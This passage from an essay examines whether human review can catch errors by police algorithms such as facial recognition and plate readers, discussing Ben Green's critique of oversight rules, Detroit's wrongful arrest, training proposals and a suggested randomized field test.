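Nearly all of these rules depend on a person noticing the machine's mistake. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people can't do this reliably. Of the 41 laws and policy documents he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

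Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "accept". People with real discretion often use it badly, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it precisely enough to tell whether a particular review qualifies.

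He argues that the problem arises because governments usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making the prediction unaided. Having a human reviewer also makes a poor system seem safe and gives its buyers and sellers someone to blame. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy detectives, although the department's leaders had chosen the software.

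According to Green, the same chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If so, a reviewer as good as the one in the gun detection example would raise the share of correct leads from 4 per cent to only about 17 per cent. Three such reviewers would raise it to about 82 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. Detroit's police told Michigan Public that their policy has "three independent sign offs", but three people who compare the same two photographs are not really independent.

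The main objection to Green's argument is that people resisted bad advice in several of the studies described earlier. For example, the West Point cadets and the Dutch civil servants did so, as did the child welfare workers in Pennsylvania to a lesser extent. Green himself cites the child welfare study as an exception to most of the evidence.

These people had information besides the machine's output, such as a guide to wing shapes, contradictory evidence about a teacher or a family's records. Green's mismatch is most serious when the reviewer has only what the machine had, as in a second look at two photographs. The criticism is much weaker when the reviewer looks for new facts. An officer who reads a plate and sees a car where the record describes a motorcycle isn't trying to outperform the camera at its own task. The same is true of an officer who checks a date of birth or a bank record.

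### Making police prove that the check works

Green would require institutions to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the system is, and Green includes police facial recognition among these. For other uses, it would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on human discretion. If staff were supposed to correct the algorithm's output, the agency would test whether people can do so, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring its staff afterwards.

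The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Under a similar rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments can't use surveillance technology without the council's approval.

A small police department could hardly run laboratory experiments for every product, and officers might catch more errors in a test without danger or time pressure than they would on duty. National bodies could share the work, though results from one force may not apply to another. But even the encouraging studies show only that people caught errors in one setting, so it seems right that a force relying on officers to catch them should need evidence from a setting similar to its own.

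### Training and prompts

Detroit's settlement requires annual training on the facial recognition and line-up rules. Detectives in units that use the technology also learn how a search works, why poor images make it less reliable, and that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin. Detectives need this training to know the rules, but the research on automation bias described earlier gives less reason to expect that it will make them notice a wrong match.

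In *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias*, Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer propose changing how officers think during an encounter. They describe a cycle in which software gives officers biased information, officers respond to the public in a biased way, and their incident reports feed the bias back into the software. To break the cycle, they recommend training and small prompts that encourage officers to deliberate, approach people with empathy, ask for their point of view and write detailed reports.

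Some of these ideas fit the cases well. Asking Thompson whether he had a brother might have ended the stop sooner. If a report recorded "alert, no evidence found", the next officer would not count that alert as a shooting. But the proposal is a framework, and its appeal is not evidence that it works.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Tested on police responding to alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions to verify | Automation bias persists in experiments | No |
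| Explanations of the machine's advice | No clear benefit in two Dutch police experiments | No, only on choices of where to send or patrol |
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Improved decisions in experiments cited by Green | No |
| Training officers to question their first reading of a scene | Less force and fewer discretionary arrests in Chicago | No |
| Prompts for deliberation, empathy and asking people's views | Proposed as a package by Dittmann and colleagues | No |

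It is hard to have officers decide before they see the machine's answer, because the alert is what makes them look. A plate reader could get round this by showing only that a nearby plate needs checking, then displaying the record once the officer has entered the vehicle's type and colour. An officer who had just entered "blue SUV" would find it hard to overlook that the record described a motorcycle.

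A force could test this by introducing the extra step in half its patrol cars, chosen at random, and sending all of them occasional staged alerts for unmarked police vehicles. In some alerts, the recorded make or colour would not match the vehicle. The force could then count how many officers in each group called off the mismatched stops, and measure how long the correct stops took.
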